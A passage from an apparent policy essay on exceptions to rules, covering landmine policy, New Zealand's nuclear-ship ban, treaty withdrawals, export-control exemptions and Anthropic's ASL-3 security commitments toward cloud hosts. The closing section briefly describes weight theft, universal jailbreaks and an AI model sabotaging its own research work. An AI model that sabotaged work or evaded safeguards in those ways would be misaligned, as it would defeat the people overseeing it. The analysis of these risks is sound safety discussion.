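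President Trump cancelled the policy in January 2020. The White House said the limits could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* (Kimball and Gordaneer, 2022) reports that President Biden restored the limits on 21 June 2022. He also banned the export of antipersonnel mines, except for use in detecting, removing or destroying mines.

In November 2024, after Ukraine asked for antipersonnel mines, the Biden administration agreed to send them, and it approved a second batch twelve days later (Stimson Center, *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*). Officials called this a "limited exception" to the transfer ban (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Nothing in the 2022 policy provided for such an exception, so the administration made one when it needed it. The Korean clause did not help because it concerned use in another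 part of the world.

Ukraine was a party to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to acquire or use antipersonnel mines, so the American exception helped it break its own commitment. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) found that photos and videos increasingly indicated new use by Ukrainian forces, though the scale remained unclear.

The 2022 land mine limits lasted about three and a half years. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a memorandum rescinding them and ordering a new policy within 90 days (Department of War, 2025). The memorandum became public on 19 December through a Washington Post report, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

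An interim policy memorandum, which applies until a new policy replaces it, sets no express geographic limits. It permits only "non-persistent" mines, which must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. The Department of Defense had put the chance of such a mine remaining active at six in a million, although ordnance experts have long warned of high failure rates. Regional commanders may authorize use in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", and need only notify the secretary afterwards, as soon as practicable. The commanders who use the mines therefore also decide whether the circumstances are exceptional. They must give effective advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". The memorandum does not require them to report their decision to Congress.

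No final policy appears to be public. In April 2026, a month after the 90 days ended, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) was still asking what the current policy was. The organization had reviewed images that suggested American forces had scattered anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March. The delivery system they apparently used can also carry antipersonnel mines, but the cited images showed only anti-vehicle mines.

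The Korean exception explains only part of this. The limits were lifted twice because a new president thought they endangered American troops, and a policy without the exception would have been at least as open to that objection. American practice also changed less than American policy. Abramson records only one isolated use of antipersonnel mines, in Afghanistan in 2002, while successive presidents tightened and loosened the rules. The clearest case of an exception doing damage is the 2024 transfer, which relied on a new exception rather than the Korean one.

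### New Zealand refuses to look away

New Zealand faced the same choice as Japan and decided the other way. In July 1984 the Labour Party under David Lange won an election after promising to keep nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships out of the country's ports. New Zealand was allied with the United States and Australia under the ANZUS treaty of 1951, and American warships had regularly visited.

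The United States proposed a visit by the *USS Buchanan*, an ageing, conventionally powered destroyer. The ship could launch nuclear depth charges, but many officials on both sides thought it unlikely to be carrying any. Lange's government could have followed Japan's approach by admitting the ship, asking nothing and telling voters that it trusted its ally to respect the policy. Instead, it refused the visit in early February 1985 because it could not be sure that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, and the Americans would not say.

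The United States quickly cancelled joint exercises and cut back the intelligence and training it gave New Zealand's forces. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS. It did not impose trade sanctions, and New Zealand kept its alliance with Australia and its membership in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

Parliament then turned the policy into law. The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987 lets the prime minister approve a foreign warship's visit only if "satisfied" that it will carry no nuclear explosive device, and it bans nuclear-powered ships from port. The act exempts ships in distress and ships exercising the right of innocent passage through territorial waters. These exceptions apply to every country, and neither lets an ally bring nuclear weapons into port.

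The law also avoids a conflict that had seemed inevitable, because the prime minister decides from the advice available and the visiting navy need not declare anything. This did not persuade the Americans at the time, but their 1991 decision to take nuclear weapons off surface ships eventually helped. Military cooperation revived from about 2010, and in November 2016 the destroyer *USS Sampson* became the first American warship to visit in more than thirty years, after Prime Minister John Key approved the visit under the act.

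New Zealand kept its rule and lost its American security guarantee for decades. How much the loss mattered depends on how much the country needed the guarantee. It had no hostile neighbour, and Australia remained its ally. Japan, with the Soviet Union and China nearby, would have risked much more by insisting on the same rule in the 1960s. Denmark faced a similar problem in April 1988, when its parliament voted that the government should remind each visiting warship of the nuclear ban. Britain and the United States protested, the prime minister called an election over the vote, and the parties afterwards agreed on milder wording.

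### Joint operations under the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty extends New Zealand's approach to a large group of states. Its ban on assistance has no interoperability article, although some governments asked for one. In a memorandum for delegates negotiating the cluster munitions treaty in Dublin, Corsi and Rogers (2008) report that states also raised the problem of joint operations in the landmine talks, and that the conference rejected proposals to change the text.

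The treaty's parties still had to fight alongside the United States, and many, like Britain, declared what they would refuse to do. Canada told its forces not to ask others to use mines, "even indirectly". Sweden held that merely joining an operation with a state outside the treaty did not count as encouragement.

Most of these statements relied on a test of whether the assistance is connected to a particular use of mines, which Corsi and Rogers take from a legal commentary by Stuart Maslen. Under this test, a party may give general logistical support to an ally that uses mines, but may not support a specific operation in which the ally lays them. A medic may treat a soldier who was injured while laying mines, because the treatment does not contribute to the laying.

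Some parties wrote the same idea into national law. Canada's implementing act lets Canadian forces join operations with a state outside the treaty as long as this does not amount to "active assistance" in the forbidden act. Australia's act protects "mere participation", and Britain's Landmines Act 1998 provides a defence for conduct in certain international military operations. The treaty itself has no such exception, so these national ones lack the treaty authority that Article 21 has. A government that applied its own too broadly would have to defend its conduct against an unqualified ban on assistance.

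Armies also found practical ways to handle their legal differences. During the Kosovo war in 1999, NATO allowed members to refuse bombing missions they considered unlawful. In Iraq in 2003, coalition members could issue a "red card" against a target, even if they were only supporting the strike. Michael Kelly, a former Australian military lawyer, recalled that the Americans generally accepted these refusals. American military lawyers warned their own side that the landmine ban could affect refuelling, transport and planning with allies. They also drew up guidelines in advance for special forces working with British and Australian units.

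Corsi and Rogers chose examples that supported their argument against an exception. The red cards mostly concerned targets, not landmines, and since the United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1997, its allies seldom had to refuse to help with them. The record shows that armies with different rules can plan around the differences, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the Americans had laid mines in every campaign.

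### Five departures, and one from the other treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased (Liang (2025), *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's prime minister made a similar statement in April.

The three Baltic states deposited their notices of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty at the United Nations on 27 June 2025 (Human Rights Watch, *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025). Finland followed on 10 July and Poland in August. Under the treaty, each withdrawal took effect six months after notice was given. These were the first withdrawals in the treaty's history (the mine-clearance charity MAG, *2026 Landmine Monitor out now*, 2026).

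The five were giving up a commitment they had carried out. Finland had destroyed a million mines by 2015 and Poland more than a million by 2016, according to a report on ReliefWeb. Abramson writes that Finland, Lithuania and Poland now plan to produce new ones. Finland also planned to start training conscripts to use them in 2026 (Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*).

The remaining parties expressed "regret" at their meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought the final text was too weak. There has been no wider exodus so far. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined, and the treaty now binds 162 countries (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story).

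The five departures appear to support a common argument for exceptions, which is that states under serious pressure will abandon a ban that has none, but may stay in one that makes some allowance for them. Supporters can add that the cluster munitions treaty, which has an exception in Article 21, has lost only one member.

That one was Lithuania. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, with 103 of 141 members in favour, and the withdrawal took effect in March 2025. The comparison looks quite different when it covers the same countries under both treaties:

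| State | Mine Ban Treaty (no interoperability article) | Cluster munitions treaty (Article 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Left December 2025 | Never joined |
| Latvia | Left December 2025 | Never joined |
| Lithuania | Left December 2025 | Left March 2025 |
| Finland | Left January 2026 | Never joined |
| Poland | Left February 2026 | Never joined |
| Norway | Still a party | Still a party |

Of the five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty, only Lithuania had joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and it left that treaty first. The other four never joined, despite the interoperability exception in Article 21. Finland stayed out even though it was one of the twelve governments whose paper on interoperability preceded that article. Finland and Poland both joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012, although it has no such article. Norway, which also borders Russia, has remained in both treaties.

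### What an exception can keep in place

The five governments left because they wanted to be able to use mines themselves, on their own soil, against a Russian invasion. An interoperability exception would not have allowed this, because it covers what a party may do alongside an ally. Even on the broadest reading of Article 21, a party may not itself use the weapon.

The public case for leaving the cluster munitions treaty has the same basis. In *NATO's Collective Defense vs. the Cluster Munitions Convention*, an opinion article published by Ukrinform, John Nagl and Dan Rice complain that NATO members such as Norway and Lithuania cannot deploy a weapon they need for defence. Nagl and Rice want all of NATO to leave the treaty, and call it impractical to defend Europe with 32 forces that follow different weapon bans. Article 21 was supposed to solve this problem, but they evidently think it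 does not go far enough, because troops who cannot fire the weapon still leave a gap in the defence.

Only an exception allowing mines in self-defence, or at least along a threatened border, might have kept the five in the treaty. That would have left little of the ban, since most governments that lay mines can describe their purpose as defence. The United States sought a narrower exception of this kind in 1997, for Korea. The negotiators' refusal kept the United States out of the treaty, but it also meant they did not have to explain to Finland or Poland why only one dangerous border deserved an exemption.

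The claim that exceptions keep members in is more plausible when the pressure comes from an ally. The best comparison is between Japan and New Zealand, which the United States asked to accept ships whose weapons it would not discuss. Japan let the ships in without challenging this and kept both its alliance and its declared principles, while New Zealand refused and lost its American security guarantee. If a Japanese government had faced that choice openly in the 1960s, it might well have dropped the third principle, leaving the other two with less political support. An exception may therefore have helped the Japanese pledge survive. But in practice the pledge stopped the United States only from storing weapons ashore, while Japanese voters believed that it also covered weapons on ships in port.

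Two countries are too few to settle the question, especially when their neighbours are so different. The sample is also biased, because secret permissions enter the record only after someone exposes them. Other pledges that look intact may have exceptions like Hansen's.

Under both treaties, a party at war stays bound until the war ends, which may have encouraged states to leave early. A government that expects to need a banned weapon must withdraw while it is still at peace, before it knows whether war will come, and Nagl and Rice see this as a reason to withdraw now. Without this rule Lithuania might have waited, but the rule also prevents a party from dropping the ban just when civilians most need it.

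Ukraine could no longer withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to engage further within it. Ukraine is still legally bound by the ban, but Landmine Monitor, the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found in 2026 that it had been using antipersonnel mines.

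## Export-control exemptions for partners and supply chains

When a government refuses to sell a technology to a rival, its allies' companies may sell the rival the same thing. The government can exempt those companies from its rule or try to bind them too. The United States has done both, first in its controls on the Soviet bloc and now in those on China, which aim to limit China's access to advanced chips and so to advanced AI.

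An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular buyer. A licence exception in the regulations lets exporters ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets certain conditions. How strict a licence requirement is in practice depends on how readily officials grant licences. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, on its Entity List of foreign organizations that need a licence to receive American goods. But *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a House Select Committee on the CCP investigation of the equipment trade with China, reports that the department adopted a permissive policy for SMIC and then licensed sales of chipmaking equipment to it.

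The "foreign direct product" rules go further than either, because they apply to goods that never enter the United States. A machine that a European company builds in Europe can need an American licence if the company made it with American technology, software or tools. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to widen this reach. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers certain chipmaking machines that merely contain a chip made with American tools. The bureau told exporters to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the rule applied. Since modern chipmaking machines contain many chips, the rule's practical reach depended largely on whom the bureau exempted.

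### CoCom's weekly exceptions

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris, coordinated the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had fifteen by 1953, including Japan. It had no treaty and could not punish anyone. Its members agreed on lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. Most of their arguments were about "dual-use" industrial goods, such as computers and jet engines, which have both civilian and military uses.

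The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) describes how a firm could request an exception to sell an embargoed item. The firm's government took the request to a weekly meeting, where the members considered what the item could do, who would use it and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. Every member had to agree, and each approval covered one sale. A decision was due within 18 days, though the United States often took much longer.

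CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977. Prices rose by roughly 80 percent over that decade, so the real value still grew about tenfold. The average approved sale also became larger, rising from about $133,000 in the years 1971 to 1975 to about $256,000 in 1977. The committee turned down very few requests:

| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
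|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

These counts make CoCom look more lenient than it was. In 1976 governments requested exceptions worth $446 million and received $162 million. They withdrew only 36 of their 1,057 requests, but those 36 were worth $187 million. Some governments may have withdrawn requests because they expected a veto. Firms also had little reason to apply for sales that stood no chance, so the counts omit those sales.

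The United States had the longest and strictest control list of any member, and it also asked for the most exceptions. It accounted for about half of the approved exceptions for most of the 1970s. The main reason was its lead in computers. They were among the most frequent items on the embargo list, and often only American firms could supply them. Approved computer sales rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977.

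The United States was also the strictest judge of other members' requests. It objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977, and the counts for 1974 to 1977 show no refusal of an American request. French officials concluded that members blocked sales of technology they did not yet have and dropped their objections once they had it. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that such charges might well be unfounded, and congressional auditors who examined 76 delayed cases found that the American review process was too elaborate to meet the deadline. Even if the charges were unfounded, a rule loses some of its authority when its main sponsor is also the largest user of its exceptions.

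Exceptions also helped Washington avoid enforcing its own law. The Battle Act of the early 1950s provided for ending American aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, unless the president found that stopping the aid would harm American security. A CoCom exception gave him grounds for such a finding. The United States never cut off aid under the act, and the Office of Technology Assessment attributes this to policy and does not assume that every ally complied.

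A member could also declare a "national interest exception" and go ahead with a sale that CoCom had refused. A State Department official estimated that members had done this about twelve times in thirty years. More often, governments kept awkward cases from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

Even so, the embargo survived. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that CoCom had worked with reasonable success for nearly thirty years, and German officials expected it to collapse if anyone tried to make it a formal organization. Its exceptions also did less damage because each covered a single transaction and the other members could stop it.

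### The nuclear suppliers' waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members export nuclear technology, gave India a much broader exception in 2008. The group had formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel to a country outside the five recognized nuclear powers only if that country opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India could not meet this condition because it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

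The United States wanted to trade with India anyway, but Congress first had to make an exception to American law. A December 2006 act let the president waive several requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains. Washington then asked the suppliers' group, which decides by consensus, to exempt India from its rule as well.

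In return, India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under inspection. Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists India's other commitments, which included signing an additional inspection agreement, not transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology, and aligning its export controls with the group's. India had also promised not to test nuclear weapons, but several governments wanted there to be consequences if it broke that promise.

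According to Pacific Forum (2019), the last dispute was over whether the waiver should automatically end all cooperation if India tested again. After two days of talks, Austria and Ireland were still holding out. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, had issued a statement reaffirming his country's commitments, and the chief American negotiator said it provided the "necessary reassurance and momentum". On 6 September 2008 the group approved the waiver without the automatic cut-off. WILPF, a women's peace organization, accused the United States of strong-arming six governments that had opposed the waiver.

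The final text of the NSG waiver does not directly mention future nuclear tests (Rediff, *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document*, 2008). It describes India's commitments as the "basis" for the waiver, but Varadarajan (2008) points out that Mukherjee's statement is not formally part of the waiver.

The Indian government could therefore call the result a "clean waiver" in a statement that the Embassy of India published. The exception has no end date, but suppliers must report their transfers to each other at each annual meeting, so the group can at least follow how members use it.

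The waiver covered only India, the largest of the few states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group's condition made a practical difference mainly to those states, because nearly every state without nuclear weapons had already accepted full inspections under the treaty.

Pakistan, also a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, did not get a waiver. China, which joined the group in 2004, still built more reactors there, at Chashma and near Karachi. The group's rules exempt contracts that a supplier made before joining, and China argued that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the reactors. American officials disputed this because China had not mentioned the additional reactors when it joined. China's legal argument relied on this older exception and did not need the Indian waiver as a precedent. But the waiver made it harder for other members to object on principle, since they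 had just agreed to supply India.

### Allied chip plants in China

The American chip controls that began in October 2022 immediately affected the supply chains of allies and partners. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make memory chips in China, and Taiwan's TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. All three needed American equipment to keep these plants running. The United States first gave them temporary permission, then made the plants "validated end-users", a status with no expiry date that let them receive approved equipment without a separate licence for each shipment.

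In 2025 the Commerce Department decided to end this status on 31 December. It said it would license what the plants needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. Annual licences replaced the open-ended permission, and the first covered 2026.

The same companies still benefit, but under an annual licence they must state what they need, and officials can reduce the exception by letting the licence expire. This makes planning harder for the companies, because a chip plant takes years to pay for itself and its owner now knows only a year ahead whether it can get parts.

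### The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands

Five companies supply an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American. ASML is Dutch and dominates lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. If an American ban stopped only the American companies, China could still buy from Tokyo Electron and from ASML, the hardest of the five to replace.

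The December 2024 rule could have covered both foreign companies, but it exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The bureau exempted them because their governments belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the legal authority to control the most important equipment themselves. For the controls that apply to China as a whole, the exemption depends on where the exporter is located, so a machine exported from the Netherlands is exempt, but one exported from Malaysia by a Dutch company's subsidiary is not. A company headquartered in China cannot use the exemption, even when it exports from an exempt country.

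Japan and the Netherlands had already adopted similar country-wide controls on the most advanced tools after American diplomacy, but their rules on particular Chinese companies are looser. According to the select committee, no ally has matched the American restrictions on supplying all tools and services to companies on the Entity List. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls servicing the major gap. ASML and Tokyo Electron are still allowed to service machines in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, including machines they could no longer sell there, but American companies are not.

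China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The select committee found that the non-American toolmakers had substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as the United States tightened its rules on the American ones. It concluded that the controls had created "an unlevel playing field".

The 2024 exemption cannot have caused that increase, because the bureau issued it in December of the same year. It continued an arrangement in which allied companies already followed their own governments' rules. American toolmakers also sold a great deal to China. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports the committee's figures for China's share of each company's 2024 sales:

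| Company | Headquarters | China's share of 2024 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 44 percent |
| Lam Research | United States | 42 percent |
| KLA | United States | 41 percent |
| ASML | Netherlands | 36 percent |
| Applied Materials | United States | 36 percent |

If allied companies had taken over the business that American ones gave up, the difference would probably be wider. Most of the growth probably came from equipment that nobody had banned, such as tools for older kinds of chips. The committee has stronger evidence on sales to restricted companies, but its partial figures for early 2025 show those sales falling slightly for non-American toolmakers.

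ASML's dependence on China has since declined. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that China is expected to account for roughly 20 percent of the company's 2026 revenue. The exemption stayed in place during this time, so an exemption alone does not reliably predict how much a company will sell.

### Affiliates, and a cap that moves

Companies named in export restrictions can also get around them by buying through a company that is not on the list. The select committee found that Lam Research may have moved some sales between 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese companies to newer substitute companies, which the United States did not restrict until later. The committee did not allege that any toolmaker had broken the law.

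In September 2025 the bureau tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule. If a company on the Entity List owns at least 50 percent of a subsidiary, the subsidiary faces the same restrictions, and so does any company that the subsidiary at least half owns. The committee welcomed the rule but warned that Chinese companies can help each other evade controls without formal ownership. Because the threshold is fixed, they also know how large a stake they can hold without triggering the restrictions.

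The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China also suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics need. The suspension in effect exempted every unlisted affiliate, in exchange for a concession that had nothing to do with whether the affiliates were dangerous.

The United States made a different kind of exception for Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. The next month, the bureau began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming against them. Exporters had to show that American customers had enough supply, check their buyers and have the chips tested in the United States.

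They also had to cap the total computing performance of the chips shipped to China at half of what American customers had received of the same product. China can therefore buy up to a third of the combined American and Chinese total, and its allowance grows in proportion to American purchases. The cap preserves an American lead in this one product but sets no fixed limit on the computing power China can acquire, which is the quantity that matters if the worry is what Chinese developers could train.

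The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau considers these less of a threat, but a data centre can run them on the same chips as restricted work, so the exemption depends on someone checking what the customer runs.

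The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. As in CoCom, the country that wrote the rule has accommodated its own industry. The reporting requirement improves on many of the exceptions described so far, because it should give the bureau a record of how many chips companies ship under the exemption.

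### The arithmetic of coverage

An exemption can weaken a rule by more than its own size, because trade moves towards it. Suppose a share *s* of the trade is exempt from the start, and a share *d* of the remaining trade then shifts into the exempt channel. The rule still covers

(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)

of the trade. To take purely illustrative numbers, let *s* be 0.3 and *d* be 0.5. The rule then covers 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or 35 percent. On paper it exempts 30 percent of the trade, but 65 percent now escapes it. If only a tenth of the remaining trade shifted, the rule would still cover 63 percent, so the damage depends heavily on how easily buyers can switch.

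The formula assumes that nothing controls the exempt channel. In the Dutch and Japanese case, the partners have rules of their own. If these stop a share *e* of what would pass through the exempt channel, total coverage becomes

(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*) + *e*[1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)].

With the same illustrative numbers, coverage is 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.87 when *e* is 0.8, but only 0.48 when *e* is 0.2. Exempting a partner with strict controls therefore loses fairly little coverage, even if a lot of trade moves there, while exempting a lax partner loses about half.

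Nobody has published reliable values of *d* or *e* for chipmaking equipment. The toolmakers' sales figures combine diverted orders with ordinary growth in Chinese demand, and a dollar spent on a common cleaning tool adds as much to them as a dollar spent on lithography. The difference between tools matters because the Netherlands has refused to allow exports to China of extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced lithography tools, which sell for hundreds of millions of dollars each. A control can miss most of the trade by value and still block the one machine a chip plant cannot do without. By contrast, the Indian waiver exempted only one country but defeated much of the rule's purpose.

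### The MATCH Act and the case for exemptions

Congress is considering whether to end the exemption for allies that do not match American controls. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, would give allied countries 150 days to adopt equivalent controls on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. ModernAction, a website that summarizes legislation, notes that officials could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that allies were making clear progress.

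The bill would also write existing controls into law, making them harder for a president to trade away than the affiliates rule was. Its supporters see the present exemption as a gap that China exploits. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) points out that China has imported hundreds of deep ultraviolet lithography machines from the Netherlands and that these need constant servicing by ASML. The machines are an older type but can still help make advanced chips.

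In late November lawmakers were negotiating to attach the bill to the annual defence policy act, as Stan (2026) reported in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament that the bill went "way too far" and that he would ask the American government not to enforce it if it passed. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. On 30 November Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and that there was no leakage from Europe. His claim is compatible with the American complaint, because servicing a machine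 in China is legal under Dutch rules, so it does not count as a leak.

These governments make the usual argument for exemptions, that allies would not have cooperated without them. The argument has some historical support. In 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union wide steel pipe for an oil pipeline. West Germany cancelled its contracts under pressure, but Britain, Italy and Japan did not, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year. The Soviet Union also expanded its own pipe production.

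Twenty years later the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk recounts the episode but calls the comparison with the MATCH Act imperfect, because Europeans regarded the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, whereas a ban on equipment sales threatens the profits of particular companies. Washington has also been negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese for years.

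The Dutch record supports both sides. The Netherlands criticized the American restrictions in 2023 but limited exports of ASML's advanced machines itself that same year, and Stan notes that it has repeatedly tightened those limits. It did this without being subject to the American rule, which suggests that an ally will cooperate when it keeps control of its own policy. But it acted under American pressure and has still not banned servicing, and an exemption with no deadline gave it little reason to go further.

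Another argument for exemptions is that companies would otherwise remove American parts from their products to escape American law. This would be difficult at present because a toolmaker would have to avoid both American components and any chip made on American equipment, and the bureau presumes that every chip was made on such equipment. The select committee likewise argues that the United States could already extend its rule to any foreign chipmaking tool. Over a decade or more, the incentive might matter, especially if allied governments paid for the alternatives.

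China has the stronger incentive to replace foreign equipment and is already doing so. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14 percent of their home market in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2020. ChinaTalk reports that their etching and deposition tools are at or near the level advanced chips require, but that their lithography tools are far behind. If the MATCH Act passed, Chinese engineers who now work for ASML and Tokyo Electron could continue to maintain many of those companies' machines, and local suppliers could provide some of the parts.

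Without an exemption, a share *k* of the trade might escape because allies refuse to enforce the rule or suppliers design around it, leaving 1 − *k* covered. On the illustrative numbers above, exempting a partner with strict controls leaves 87 percent covered, so the exemption is worth having if *k* would be more than 13 percent. For a partner with lax controls, *k* would have to exceed 52 percent. The case for exempting the Netherlands and Japan is therefore good for the advanced machines they already refuse to sell, but much weaker for servicing, where they have no comparable ban and the exemption leaves it almost entirely uncontrolled.

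## AI companies' security pledges and the cloud providers that host their models

An AI model can only answer questions on a machine that has its weights loaded. Anthropic sells its Claude models both directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those companies' data centres in many parts of the world hold copies of the weights. A young AI company can hardly build enough data centres to serve all its customers, and many businesses would rather buy a model from the cloud provider that already holds their data.

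A developer can encrypt its model's weights in storage and in transit, but the host's machines must be able to use them to run the model. The developer's promise to protect the weights therefore depends partly on the host's physical security, staff and software. All three hosts also build their own AI models, so they could benefit from a rival's weights. A state that belongs to a weapons treaty has a similar problem when it plans a joint operation with an ally that doesn't, though the ally usually isn't a competitor.

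### The attackers ASL-3 had to stop

Anthropic's security promise was unusually specific for most of 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) defined AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment safeguards for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.1, published in March 2025, required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and listed the attackers.

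The policy covered threats from criminal hackers, hacktivists, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. Anthropic reasoned that the model should not add much to the harm such groups could already do.

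Nothing in the list exempted hosts. For both security and deployment safeguards, the policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the criteria "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". This is the opposite of an interoperability exception, because it extends the rule to the partner's environment. But it only required a written explanation, which went mainly to the chief executive, the board and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, while the public was to get a summary.

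Anthropic's rules required it to delete the weights if it could meet neither the standard nor an equivalent interim measure. The company expected this to be rarely necessary, but the requirement gave it a strong reason not to promise protection against attackers it could not stop.

### The footnote on insiders

A footnote to the words "internal employees" limited the promise. In version 2.1, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly expert spies on staff. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover every "sophisticated" insider and every state-compromised one.

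"Sophisticated" here described an insider who had standing access to "systems that process model weights", or who could request temporary access, regardless of skill. A skilled hacker in the accounts department without such access therefore counted as basic and remained in scope.

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog, which is still included in later versions. For chemical and biological weapons, it worried that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. In its view, the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal the weights did not change the risk much. ASL-3 security also applied to models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly worried about a model sabotaging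 its work from inside.

Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision, amending a footnote" in its public log of RSP updates. Eight days after the revision, the company activated ASL-3 for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, immediately objected that outsiders could not tell how many employees had access to systems that process weights, and that the number might be large. He added that criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. Defences that need not withstand an employee may also fail against a criminal using that employee's login, although Anthropic still promised protection against criminals in its policy. Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic had been unable to meet the older standard, but he accepted that there were innocent explanations,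 such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up.

Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, which developers often fail to do when they weaken a commitment. But "minor" understates the change, because the commitment no longer covers most of the people best placed to take the weights.

### The dispute of November 2025

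Six months later, the footnote raised a question about cloud hosts. On the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, publicly argued that Anthropic was probably violating its RSP.

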